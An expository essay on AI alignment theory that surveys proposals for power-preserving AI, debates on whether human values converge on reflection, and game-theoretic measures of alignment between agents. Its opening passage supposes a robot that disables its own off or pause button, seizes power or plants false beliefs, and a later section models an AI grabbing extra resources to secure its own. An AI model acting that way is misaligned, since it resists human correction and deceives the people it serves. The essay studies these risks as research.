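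Heitzig and Potham also list possible side effects. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance if it made discoveries that only it could understand. It might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would lead them to coordinate badly. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help for good, and it might even disable its pause button if it considered itself very useful. An agent that values only people's power can therefore still have a reason to protect its own. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent testing.

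The robot is meant to avoid overwhelming people with choices, and a formula gives the ideal number of options when people sometimes choose wrongly. If a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one, the formula recommends 19 options when ζ = 2. That person would then get what they wanted only about 53% of the time.

The measure also weights every possible goal equally. A woman who could no longer visit her daughter but had gained two new ways to decorate her kitchen would count as more powerful than before. To correct this, the robot would have to find out what she cares about, which Heitzig and Potham designed it to avoid.

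## Whether human values would converge on reflection

Heitzig and Potham's robot ignores what people want partly because those wants change. But changes in values could also make powerful people less dangerous. People revise their values when they learn new facts, think for longer or notice that two of their beliefs conflict. Philosophers call the idealised version of this process reflection. If reflection would lead everyone to much the same values, a ruler who reflected before acting would pursue what everyone else would also come to want. If it wouldn't, more thought could leave people's values further apart than they are now.

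### An argument for trusting only yourself

In an essay called "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith explores an argument that we can reduce to three premises:

1. Extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong utility function leads to an outcome with almost no value by the right one.
2. Other people's values differ from mine, and would still differ after reflection.
3. Some agent will end up in sole control of the future and will optimise it to the extreme.

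If all three are true, anyone else in sole control would be dangerous to me in much the same way as an alien AI whose goal was to make paperclips.

The first premise is value fragility. Yudkowsky used it to warn about AI systems, but Carlsmith points out that it sets no minimum for how different the values must be, so the warning might apply to many humans too.

In support of the second premise, Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content with a perfect experience repeated for ever, or with bliss inside a simulation. Yudkowsky gave both as examples of futures that had lost nearly all their value. If these friends kept their views on reflection, they would be paperclip makers by Yudkowsky's standard. People also differ in more ordinary ways, since many want pleasure, status and flourishing for themselves first, then for their families and communities. Carlsmith considers it too convenient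 to assume that reflection would remove these wants or that saturation would satisfy them.

The third premise comes from Yudkowsky's expectations about advanced AI and describes a situation people have not yet faced. People have never shared a utility function, and Carlsmith observes that they live together partly because they don't have to find out what others would do with absolute power.

The atheism in his title is a lack of trust. Yudkowsky doesn't trust AI systems with the future but has some trust in human hearts, whereas the "deeper atheist" trusts only himself. Even he may be trusting himself too much. If tiny differences in values are fatal, then reading a book or falling in love could turn him into someone whose ideal world he would now consider worthless, so he should seize power before his values change.

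Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks very many humans would do far better than an AI that made paperclips, both at not killing everyone and at making the future a good place to live. He also warns against judging people or AI systems by what they would do as all-powerful dictators.

It also doesn't follow that someone whose ideal future has almost no value to me is as dangerous as a paperclip maker. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1 to me, another person's ideal future 0.01 and a universe of paperclips nothing. Either of the last two would lose me at least 99% of what I could have had, but 1% of the value of a whole galaxy might be far more than everything people enjoy today. The other person's rule would then leave me far short of the best future but unharmed, while the paperclip maker would kill me. Carlsmith dislikes the idea of living in a simulation, but would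 still give up a lot to get a universe of simulated bliss instead of paperclips.

### What human minds have in common

Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives a biological reason to expect human minds to be alike. Complex adaptations need many genes working together, but they have to evolve one gene at a time. If gene B gives a 5% advantage only to people who also have gene A, and one person in ten has A, then B's average advantage is only 0.5%. Selection for B becomes strong only once A is common. Complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species therefore depend on genes that nearly all its members share. On this view, people everywhere have the same basic emotions for the same reason that they have the same organs.

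This still allows a lot of variation in simpler traits. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* reports a reply from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years or so, but argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and still have powerful effects. Even without recent evolution, two people could have the same mechanism for sympathy but differ as much as Andreoni and Miller's students did in how much weight they give to other people's interests.

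People's shared psychology is therefore weak evidence that their values would converge, but better evidence that they would not treat each other's values as worthless. People who share basic emotions are more likely to weigh the same things differently than to ignore something that others value. As in the example of the valley with farmland and forest, giving something slightly the wrong weight does far less damage than leaving it out.

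Psychopaths may be an exception, because they seem to lack ordinary concern for others. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath shares your moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care. Yudkowsky admits that some psychopaths might refuse. Another commenter doesn't expect a psychopath to end up wanting paperclips, but doubts that other people would be happy, or even exist, in a psychopath's ideal world.

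### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI system should begin by working out what humanity would want on reflection. He described this as what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we want to be and had "grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred became the person he hopes to be, the decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

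Yudkowsky names three of the ways extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The system would look for wishes that cohere across humanity, weighing how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's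 life with cheesecake.

He began to doubt these rules before finishing the essay. If every change had to be a compromise, people might never agree on a better way to make decisions. He therefore considered letting a large enough majority rewrite the initial procedure entirely.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* does not assume that people's values would converge. Where humanity's choices are unpredictable, the system should keep options open and wait. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". In a later remark, quoted in LessWrong's explainer of the same name, he wrote that "coherent" doesn't mean people's wishes will cohere, only that the system should act on the parts that do.

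If the system shut down safely because people disagreed, somebody else could still build one that served only themselves, so the original problem would remain unsolved.

The opposite result could be worse for a minority. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind on reflection. The other 80% would protect themselves but might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. They might also vote to exclude the kind minority from later decisions. He accepted this possibility and refused to rule it out with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The programmers could switch the system off before it took irrevocable control, but they could not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

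Yudkowsky illustrates why opponents might accept such a procedure by imagining members of al-Qaeda carefully building an AI system. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they advise him to extrapolate what everyone would want if they knew more, and then realise that they should follow the same advice. This is an attractive argument for fairness, but each side in the example accepts the procedure partly because it expects reflection to prove it right. At least one side will be disappointed, and may then wish it had fought instead of accepting the procedure.

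### Why reflection might drive people apart

Beliefs about the world can be tested in ways that values can't. Someone who believes that a bridge will hold can walk onto it and find out. Yudkowsky, writing about AI systems in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, says that reality corrects wrong predictions in this way but leaves "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the choice of a utility function. Many different sets of values are consistent, and an agent that held any one of them would approve of it on reflection.

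Suppose Sally believes both that every child matters equally and that she should spend far more on her own daughter than on other children. She could resolve the conflict by giving most of her money away, or by deciding that equality is a rule for governments and not for mothers. Either change would make her consistent, and no experiment would show that either was a mistake. Her choice might depend on which argument she heard first.

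Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects early AI minds to be tangles of mechanisms whose final values depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this describes human minds well too. Classical and negative utilitarians already want opposite universes, although they think in similar ways. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which experience is the best kind of pleasure, and then regard each other's perfect worlds as nearly worthless.

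Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start together must still be close after ten metres, but this tells us little about how far apart they will be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, which may be enough to explain their present agreement.

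The random-walk comparison assumes that nothing pulls people's views together. Suppose two people's views each move by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, at every step. After n steps, their typical distance apart is √(2n), which is 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If each step also brings both views a tenth of the way back towards a common point, the typical distance levels off at √(2/(1 − 0.9²)), or about 3.2. Convergence therefore depends less on how similar people are at the start than on whether something keeps pulling their views together. Shared emotions might do this, and so might living and arguing together, which is presumably why Yudkowsky included growing up together in his proposal.

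Some of the pressures that keep people's values similar now may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people conform partly to avoid disapproval, lost trade or coercion. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A person with overwhelming power would not face such pressure.

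In an exchange two years after Carlsmith's essay appeared, Byrnes guessed that Yudkowsky was wrong to think that humans are similar enough to reach the same morality after ideal reflection. Barnett, who objects that Carlsmith's argument would make ordinary population growth look dangerous, also considers convergence highly unlikely. Neither has direct evidence, because nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions.

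People may also notice that their conclusions depend on accidents and try to correct for this. Sally might ask what she would have thought if she had heard the arguments in the opposite order. Carlsmith mentions that reflection might avoid such path-dependent results, but regards this as another convenient hypothesis.

### Values that refer to what others want

People might be safe with each other even if their values never converged. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that one of the things I want may be for you to get what you want, whatever that is. I would then not need an accurate copy of your values, and optimising my values harder would not separate them from yours, because mine refer to yours.

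How well this works depends on how much the pointer counts. Return to the selection model, and let A's utility be

U_A = X + w·U_B,

where X is everything else A wants. If X and U_B are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between A's utility and B's is w/√(1 + w²). With a million options, B can expect 3.44 when w is 1, but only 0.48 when w is 0.1. If X has a heavy tail, strong enough selection brings B's result back to the average whatever w is.

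A pointer is much more useful if A's other wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose a tenth of the million options give A everything it wants for itself. A then chooses B's favourite of these 100,000, so B gets about 4.4 even if w is tiny.

Pointing at each other doesn't strengthen the tie. If A cares about B's utility and B cares about A's, both with weight w, then

U_A = x_A + w·U_B and U_B = x_B + w·U_A,

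where x_A and x_B are what each gets for itself. Solving these gives U_A = (x_A + w·x_B)/(1 − w²), so A still weighs B's good at w relative to its own. If w were 1 there would be no such solution. Two people who are determined to do only what the other wants can spend all evening failing to choose a restaurant.

A pointer also has to survive reflection. The commenter thinks this is plausible "if you pick the right human", but not obvious. A powerful person might conclude that other people's wishes matter only when those wishes are well informed, and then give B what a wiser B would supposedly want. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky warned against doing this in everyday life. He argued that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician should not claim to be carrying out Fred's wishes.

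### Selfish wants that run out

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the argument that selfish wants would eventually be satisfied, leaving most resources for impartial goals. They expect people who become millions of times richer to spend most of the extra money on whatever gives the most slowly diminishing returns.

But the wants that last need not be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for the pleasure of owning them, or want bigger works of art than a rival has. Others might spend everything on a mistaken ideology.

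Billionaires' giving is some evidence that a very large fortune is not enough to lead most people to focus on helping strangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This may understate what they will eventually give, because some will leave fortunes to charity when they die.

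If saturation makes powerful humans safe, it might also make AI systems safe. Carlsmith asks why we couldn't make an AI's values saturate too. In principle, an AI system that wanted 50 units out of 100, and cared slightly about people, would have a reason to leave them the rest.

Saturation alone would not be enough, because a satisfied agent can still want to protect what it has. Suppose taking the other 50 units would raise the system's chance of keeping its own from 99% to 99.9%. If its utility is 1 when it keeps its own units and 0 when it doesn't, taking the rest adds 0.009 to its expected utility. It will take them unless it gives people's losses a weight of more than 0.009. An anxious human ruler would face the same temptation, but experiments show that most people have some concern for strangers, whereas designers would have to give an AI system both limited wants and enough concern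 for others.

### Practical instincts

Moral theories may exaggerate how much people differ. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people often use their theories to justify what they already feel inclined to do. People might disagree strongly in a survey about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but the commenter expects that they would act much more alike if they regularly had to make such decisions as leaders. A person who gained great power might then revise their theory to match their instincts rather than remake the universe to follow it.

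This is a good reply to some of the stranger examples. A utilitarian whose theory implied that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin would probably reconsider. The same reluctance could restrain an AI system that had learned how people react and gave those reactions more weight than people's theories.

Instincts help less in situations where no one has had any practice. People may recoil from the rats, but they have no strong feelings about which of two unfamiliar kinds of bliss is better. Putting one's own children first is also among the most widely shared instincts. If Bob and Sally both abandoned their theories and followed it, each would still want the same school place for their own child.

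### How narrow the target is

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays that includes two written with Moorhouse, argues that even if people's values became much more alike, we might still not reach a future with most of the value it could have had. One reason is that value may behave like a product of several factors, such as how many people there are, how well they live and how they treat other minds. If there are ten factors and a future achieves 80% of the ideal on each, it has only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the best possible value. A future that achieves nothing on one factor has no value, however well it does on the others.

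In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would converge on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. They doubt this would happen, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may seem alien to us. People might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it in case they had to change their lives. If there are no such truths, people's conclusions depend on where they start, how they reflect, and how they settle questions such as which experiences are best and how to trade one good off against another. There are so many possible combinations of answers to these questions that two people would be extremely unlikely to reach the same one.

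AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do. People might also reject the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, but you would probably still buy the present.

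Past moral progress is not very reassuring. We judge history by modern values, so it naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Many groups also won their rights by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do and which designers could prevent digital minds from ever wanting to do.

They are more hopeful about compromise. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that people who each want tasty food for themselves, and don't care whether anyone else starves, could all agree to build a system that feeds everyone.

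Similar values can make compromise harder. Two people who want to devote the same temple to different gods have less to trade than a worshipper and an environmentalist. Extortion could destroy much of the benefit of bargaining, since a group could demand resources by threatening to create something that another group hates. If only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone who has the right values and would bargain to promote them.

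MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%. This estimate compares the future with the best possible one and does not imply that people will be harmed. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a world driven by self-interest could become "staggeringly better" than the present and still achieve only a fraction of what was possible.

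Their project has also drawn attention to disagreement over whose reflection should count. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026 contrasted people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who want worthy successors to replace us. The first group might find a future controlled by AI successors empty, even if those successors had reflected carefully and done nothing offensive. The two groups might be able to compromise, but they can't appeal to the results of reflection until they agree on whose reflection counts.

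## Measuring the alignment of two agents

Even if reflection never brings two people's values together, we may want to know how far apart they are now. The extreme cases are easy to judge. In a zero-sum game, such as a bet between two people, one person gains what the other loses. In a common-payoff game, both always receive the same payoff, as when two partners own equal shares of a business and care only about its profits. Most situations lie between these extremes, and in 2021 Alex Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how to place them on a scale. His question has several good answers, partly because people use "alignment" both for what two agents want and for how they treat each other.

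One Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to compare the answers. The payoffs below are associated with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in any Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets more by defecting, but mutual defection brings 1 each instead of 3.

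Suppose these numbers are material payoffs, in thousands of dollars. They measure what A and B receive, which may differ from how much A and B value the outcome. Complete utilities would already include any concern the two had for each other. The dilemma doesn't require selfishness, as Parfit's example of two parents shows.

### Payoff correlation

The simplest measure is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs across all outcomes. It is −1 in a zero-sum game and 1 in a common-payoff game, and it stays the same if we change the zero or the unit of either agent's scale.

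In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's payoffs in the four outcomes are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and B's in the same order are 3, 5, 0 and 1. Both average 2.25. Multiplying A's difference from the average by B's in each outcome and adding the products gives −10.25. Each player's squared differences add up to 14.75. The correlation is therefore −10.25/14.75, or −0.69, so by this measure the game is much closer to a bet than to a partnership.

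Now suppose each player values its own payoff plus w times the other's. If the correlation between the material payoffs is r, and both vary by the same amount, the correlation between what the players want is

(r(1 + w²) + 2w) / (1 + w² + 2wr).

With w = 0.5 this comes to 0.24. It passes zero when w is about 0.40 and reaches 1 when each player counts the other's payoff as much as its own.

A correlation is the same in both directions, but two agents' concern for each other often isn't. If A's concern weight is 1 and B's is 0, the correlation is 0.39, which is higher than when both weights are 0.5. A would give up $1,000 to get B slightly more than $1,000, while B would give up nothing for A. A cooperates even though B defects, and B takes everything.

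### How concern changes the players' choices

We can also calculate how much concern for B it takes to make A cooperate. If B defects, A values defecting at 1 + w and cooperating at 5w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. If B cooperates, A values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 3 + 3w, so cooperating is better only once w exceeds 2/3. A therefore cooperates whatever B does when w is above 2/3.

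An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing its own choice alone. When both players have the same weight, the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random are as follows:

| Concern weight | Correlation between utilities | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | Both defect |
| 0.2 | −0.42 | Both defect |
| 0.3 | −0.23 | One cooperates, the other defects |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | One cooperates, the other defects |
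| 0.7 | 0.71 | Both cooperate |

The correlation rises smoothly, but behaviour changes only at 1/4 and 2/3. Behaviour does not change at 0.40, where the correlation changes sign, so an observer who treated zero correlation as the border between enemies and friends would miss both changes.

In the middle range, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. With w = 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which each player randomly cooperates two times in three, so both defect one time in nine. In the other equilibria, one player cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 5. The cooperator has less money than if both had been selfish, but values this outcome at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1.5, so by their own ranking they have not been harmed.

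### What one agent's choice does for another

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered Turner with a measure of conduct. Hold A's choice fixed and find the least and the most that B could have given A. B's alignment with A is then

(what A gets − the least) / (the most − the least).

At mutual defection, A gets 1. Since A is defecting, B could have given A anything from 1 to 5, so B scores (1 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0. At mutual cooperation, A gets 3 and could have got anything from 0 to 3, so B scores 1. If A cooperates and B defects, B scores 0 towards A while A scores 1 towards B, a difference that a correlation can't show. If B cooperates with probability q, B scores q whatever A does.

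B's utility doesn't appear in the formula, so B gets the same score for cooperating out of kindness, out of fear or by mistake. A father who deliberately loses a board game to his daughter scores 1 towards her, although the game is zero-sum. We can make the score reflect B's values by assuming that B chooses what it ranks highest. When B's choice matters to A, B then scores 0 in any zero-sum game and 1 in any common-payoff game. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.5, B scores 0 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, although B's values are the same in both cases.

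If B's choice makes no difference to A, the formula divides zero by zero. Turner suggested counting B as aligned in this case, since it can't act against A's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined, because B could equally well be a perfect ally or a perfect enemy.

This measure also doesn't show whether anyone has been harmed. In the division model with a concern weight of 0.1, Family A harms Family B when the stock is 100 units and benefits it when the stock is 1,000. Counted in units, A's choice scores 0.09 towards B in both cases. Kosoy compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done, not with what would have happened without it. Counting in logarithms would not help, since the worst possible division would then be infinitely bad and the score would be undefined.

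### Splitting a game into shared and opposed interests

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that any two-person game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If a and b are the two payoffs in some outcome, then

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The Prisoner's Dilemma splits like this:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
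|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only B cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The split also explains the correlation. The squared distances of A's payoffs from their average add up to 14.75, of which 2.25 (15%) comes from the shared part and 12.5 (85%) from the opposed part. Subtracting the second share from the first, before rounding, gives −0.69 again. This method gives the correlation whenever the two players' payoffs have equal variance. All of the opposed part comes from the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. If an enforceable contract ruled those out, A and B would have identical interests.

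Kalai and Kalai designed the split to work out what each player should get when the players can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Each player gets the best payoff in the shared part. The stronger player then adds the amount they would win in the opposed part if both played it as well as possible, and the weaker player subtracts the same amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players are equally strong, so each gets 3.

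Their main example has two hot-dog sellers who choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. Acting separately, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the first took the beach and the second the airport, they would earn $680 in total, so the shared part gives each of them $340. In the opposed part, the first seller gains $100 and the second loses $100, so the solution gives them $440 and $240. Since the second seller makes only $80 at the airport, the first pays the second $160.

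Both sellers do better than they would have done separately. But the solution also rewards threats. Suppose A and B each have 50 units, B has no choices to make, and A can burn B's crops without losing anything itself. The shared part is best when A leaves the crops alone, which gives each of them 50. In the opposed part A would burn them, which gives A an advantage of 25. The solution therefore gives A 75 and B 25. B would have had 50 if A had not existed, so the agreement harms B even though both sides had reason to sign it.

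Kalai and Kalai derive their solution from five axioms, one of which is that an extra option should never make a player worse off. This axiom is reasonable if we want people to reveal everything they could do for each other, but it is less attractive when the extra option is a way to harm the other player, such as arson.

The method also requires a common scale. Kalai and Kalai assume that both players value money in proportion to the amount, so the method would not suit a dispute between a billionaire and someone who can't pay the rent. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they explain that the split works with any number of players, but that the standard solution for the zero-sum part exists only for two.

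### Axelrod's conflict of interest

Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict in 1970. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, describes it as the share of the two players' possible joint demands that can't be met. Each player's demands range from what it gets without an agreement to the most it could ever get. Hausken takes what a player gets without an agreement to be what it can secure on its own.

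In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure 1 by defecting and could get as much as 5. If we plot A's demand against B's, the possible pairs fill a square with an area of 4 × 4 = 16. If the players can agree only on one of the four outcomes, they can meet any pair of demands up to 3 each. These pairs fill an area of 2 × 2 = 4, so 12/16 of the square is out of reach and the index is 0.75. If they can also agree on a lottery between outcomes, the area within reach grows to 6.67 and the index falls to 0.58. With lotteries and w = 0.5 for both players, the index falls to 0.20.

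Axelrod expected more conflict of interest to make hostile behaviour more likely. Hausken objects that Axelrod's index depends on payoffs that no player could reasonably hope for. In his example, two players prefer different equilibria, one worth 4 and 3 to them and the other worth 3 and 4. If neither gives way, they get 1 and 2. The index is 1/6. Hausken then gives each player a third option, with a best possible payoff of 6 for one and 5 for the other. This raises the index to 2/3, even though neither player could ever induce the other to make the choice that would yield that payoff.

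Hausken also disagrees with Axelrod about what happens when deadlock becomes less harmful. Suppose two companies want a common technical standard. Each gets 4 if the industry adopts its own standard, 3 if it adopts the other company's and t if they can't agree. Axelrod's index of conflict is 1/(4 − t)², which rises from 1/16 when t = 0 to 1/4 when t = 2, because the companies have less to gain from agreeing. Hausken argues that conflict should decrease instead. A company that loses nothing by holding out will do so, and its rival, knowing this, gives way. If deadlock would be a disaster for both, each has a reason to insist and hope that the other will back down.

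Hausken's argument works best when only one side can hold out without loss. If both companies can, neither has a reason to give way, and they may sell incompatible products. Whether we call that conflict depends on whether we care about how far apart the companies' wishes are or how likely they are to threaten each other.

### Agents that act for other people

When people delegate to AI systems, alignment matters both between each person and their own system and between the systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this with several principals, each of whom has one agent that makes all the choices. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car that has the road to itself gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the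 beachfront. A car's passenger may have different preferences from the car, such as preferring the scenic road.

To compare a principal's utility function with its agent's, Sourbut and colleagues first remove the arbitrary zero and unit. In their experiments they subtract the average utility, then divide by the square root of the sum of the squares. A's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 0.20, −0.59, 0.72 and −0.33. Any other numbers that represented the same preferences would give the same result. The individual alignment between a principal and its agent is then

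IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between their normalised utilities).

Identical preferences are at a distance of 0 and score 1, while opposite preferences are at a distance of 2 and score 0. With this normalisation, the score equals 1 − √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation, so it contains the same information as r on a different scale. An agent whose values are uncorrelated with its principal's scores 0.29, and an agent that represented A in the Prisoner's Dilemma but pursued B's payoffs would score 0.08.

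Collective alignment is a similar score for a group, based on how far each member's utility is from the group's total. For two players whose payoffs vary equally, it equals individual alignment. It is therefore 0.08 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.38 if both players have a concern weight of 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues use this score, the collective alignment (CA), to put an upper limit on the gap between ideal and achievable welfare. Ideal welfare is the average the players would get if each could have its own favourite outcome at the same time. Achievable welfare is the best average they can get together. For the two cars, ideal welfare is 6, because each would like the motorway to itself, and achievable welfare is 4, with one car on each road. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures are 5 and 3. The limit is proportional to 1 − CA, so there is no gap when alignment is perfect. For the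 Prisoner's Dilemma the limit is about 3.5, and the actual gap is 2.

The gap is an average of shortfalls, so a large one is not evidence of harm.

Sourbut and colleagues also measure how competent the agents are. An agent's individual capability is how close it comes to the best it could do for itself, given what the others do. This is Kosoy's fraction, applied to the agent's own utility. Collective capability is how far a group gets from the worst equilibrium's average towards the best achievable average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium average is 1 and the best is 3, so two faultless agents that achieved an average of 2 would score one half.

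The main theorem puts an upper limit on how much the principals can lose compared with the best achievable average. The limit is the sum of terms for how badly the agents represent their principals, the agents' mistakes and their failure to cooperate, plus a remainder that depends on whether the agents give the principals the right relative weight. The researchers tested this by varying one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, with 25 random games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment made more difference than capability, perhaps because coordination is easy in such small games. The limits were looser in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, so they are more useful for showing which failures matter than for predicting how much a real group would lose.

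Alignment was also easier than capability to estimate from limited data. An observer who sees enough outcomes and their payoffs can compare two utility functions directly. To judge capability, the observer needs to know which better choices the agents missed, and agents of fixed ability may never reveal those.

### Perfect control with bad results

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a selfish person with a perfectly faithful, perfectly competent AI agent. Both agents defect, so each person gets 1 when they could both have had 3. Neither person would gain by replacing the agent with a less faithful one, because the other agent would still defect. The cars have the same problem. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3, when they could have averaged 4.

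The loss can be almost as large as the whole range of payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 0.99, mutual defection 0.01 and being exploited 0, faithful agents still defect and lose 98% of the range. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove that perfect control guarantees the principals almost nothing. They also construct games in which collective alignment is as close to perfect as we like and every agent is faithful and faultless, yet the principals lose nearly everything in the only equilibrium.

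Getting the agents to cooperate may not be enough either. Suppose both agents share their principals' preferences exactly, but B's agent uses utilities ten times as large. Individual alignment is still perfect, because the measure ignores the scale of the utilities. If the agents cooperate by maximising the sum of their utilities, mutual cooperation gives 3 + 30 = 33, while letting B exploit A gives 0 + 50 = 50. They choose the second, which leaves A's principal with nothing, a worse result than if the agents had never learned to cooperate.

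Sourbut and colleagues prove that faithful agents who cooperate perfectly will reach an outcome where no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. An outcome in which B exploits A meets this condition. To guarantee the best average outcome for the principals, the agents' scales must also be in the right proportion to one another. Someone has to choose that proportion, and a powerful principal would presumably want to make that choice.

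The outcome with the best average can still be bad for someone. The cars achieve the best average when one takes the motorway and gets 6 while the other takes the beachfront and gets 2. The second passenger would have had 3 if both cars had been selfish. The passengers could solve this by taking turns, or by paying each other, as the hot-dog sellers do.

### High scores and bad outcomes

Correlation gives equal weight to every outcome, including ones that nobody would choose. The cars' payoffs have a correlation of 0.15, which looks like mild agreement, but most of that agreement is about avoiding a traffic jam on the beachfront road, the worst outcome for both. Without that outcome the correlation is −0.85, although the cars face the same practical choice. Sourbut and colleagues wanted to measure preferences alone, so they decided against giving weight only to outcomes that self-interested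 agents would reach, which depend on how capable the agents are. Irrelevant outcomes can therefore dominate their measure.

Two agents' values can also be highly correlated when the agents disagree badly about a single important outcome. Suppose A and B value a hundred outcomes identically, at 1 to 100. A values one more outcome at 101, and B values it at 0. The correlation is 0.94 and the individual alignment score is 0.83. B will nearly always be content with A's preferences if A is weak and has to accept whatever comes along, but if A can choose any outcome, it will choose the one B values least.

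The theorem gives B no useful guarantee here. If A were B's agent, the theorem would limit B's loss to about 200, but B can't lose more than 100 anyway. It would guarantee a loss of no more than 10 only if the alignment score were above 0.99, which requires a correlation above 0.9998.

Some scores also change when a constant is added to every payoff, even though this doesn't affect the players' preferences. Rossi (2009), in *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings*, divides each player's payoffs by that player's highest payoff. He then looks at how much each player can get when the other replies in its own interest, and at how much the two can get together. The index is 0 if some outcome is best for everyone, and can't exceed 0.83 with two players. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0.67, but adding 5 to every payoff lowers this to 0.33. Sourbut and colleagues' normalisation avoids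 this problem, but they still have to choose how to measure distance and how much weight to give each outcome.

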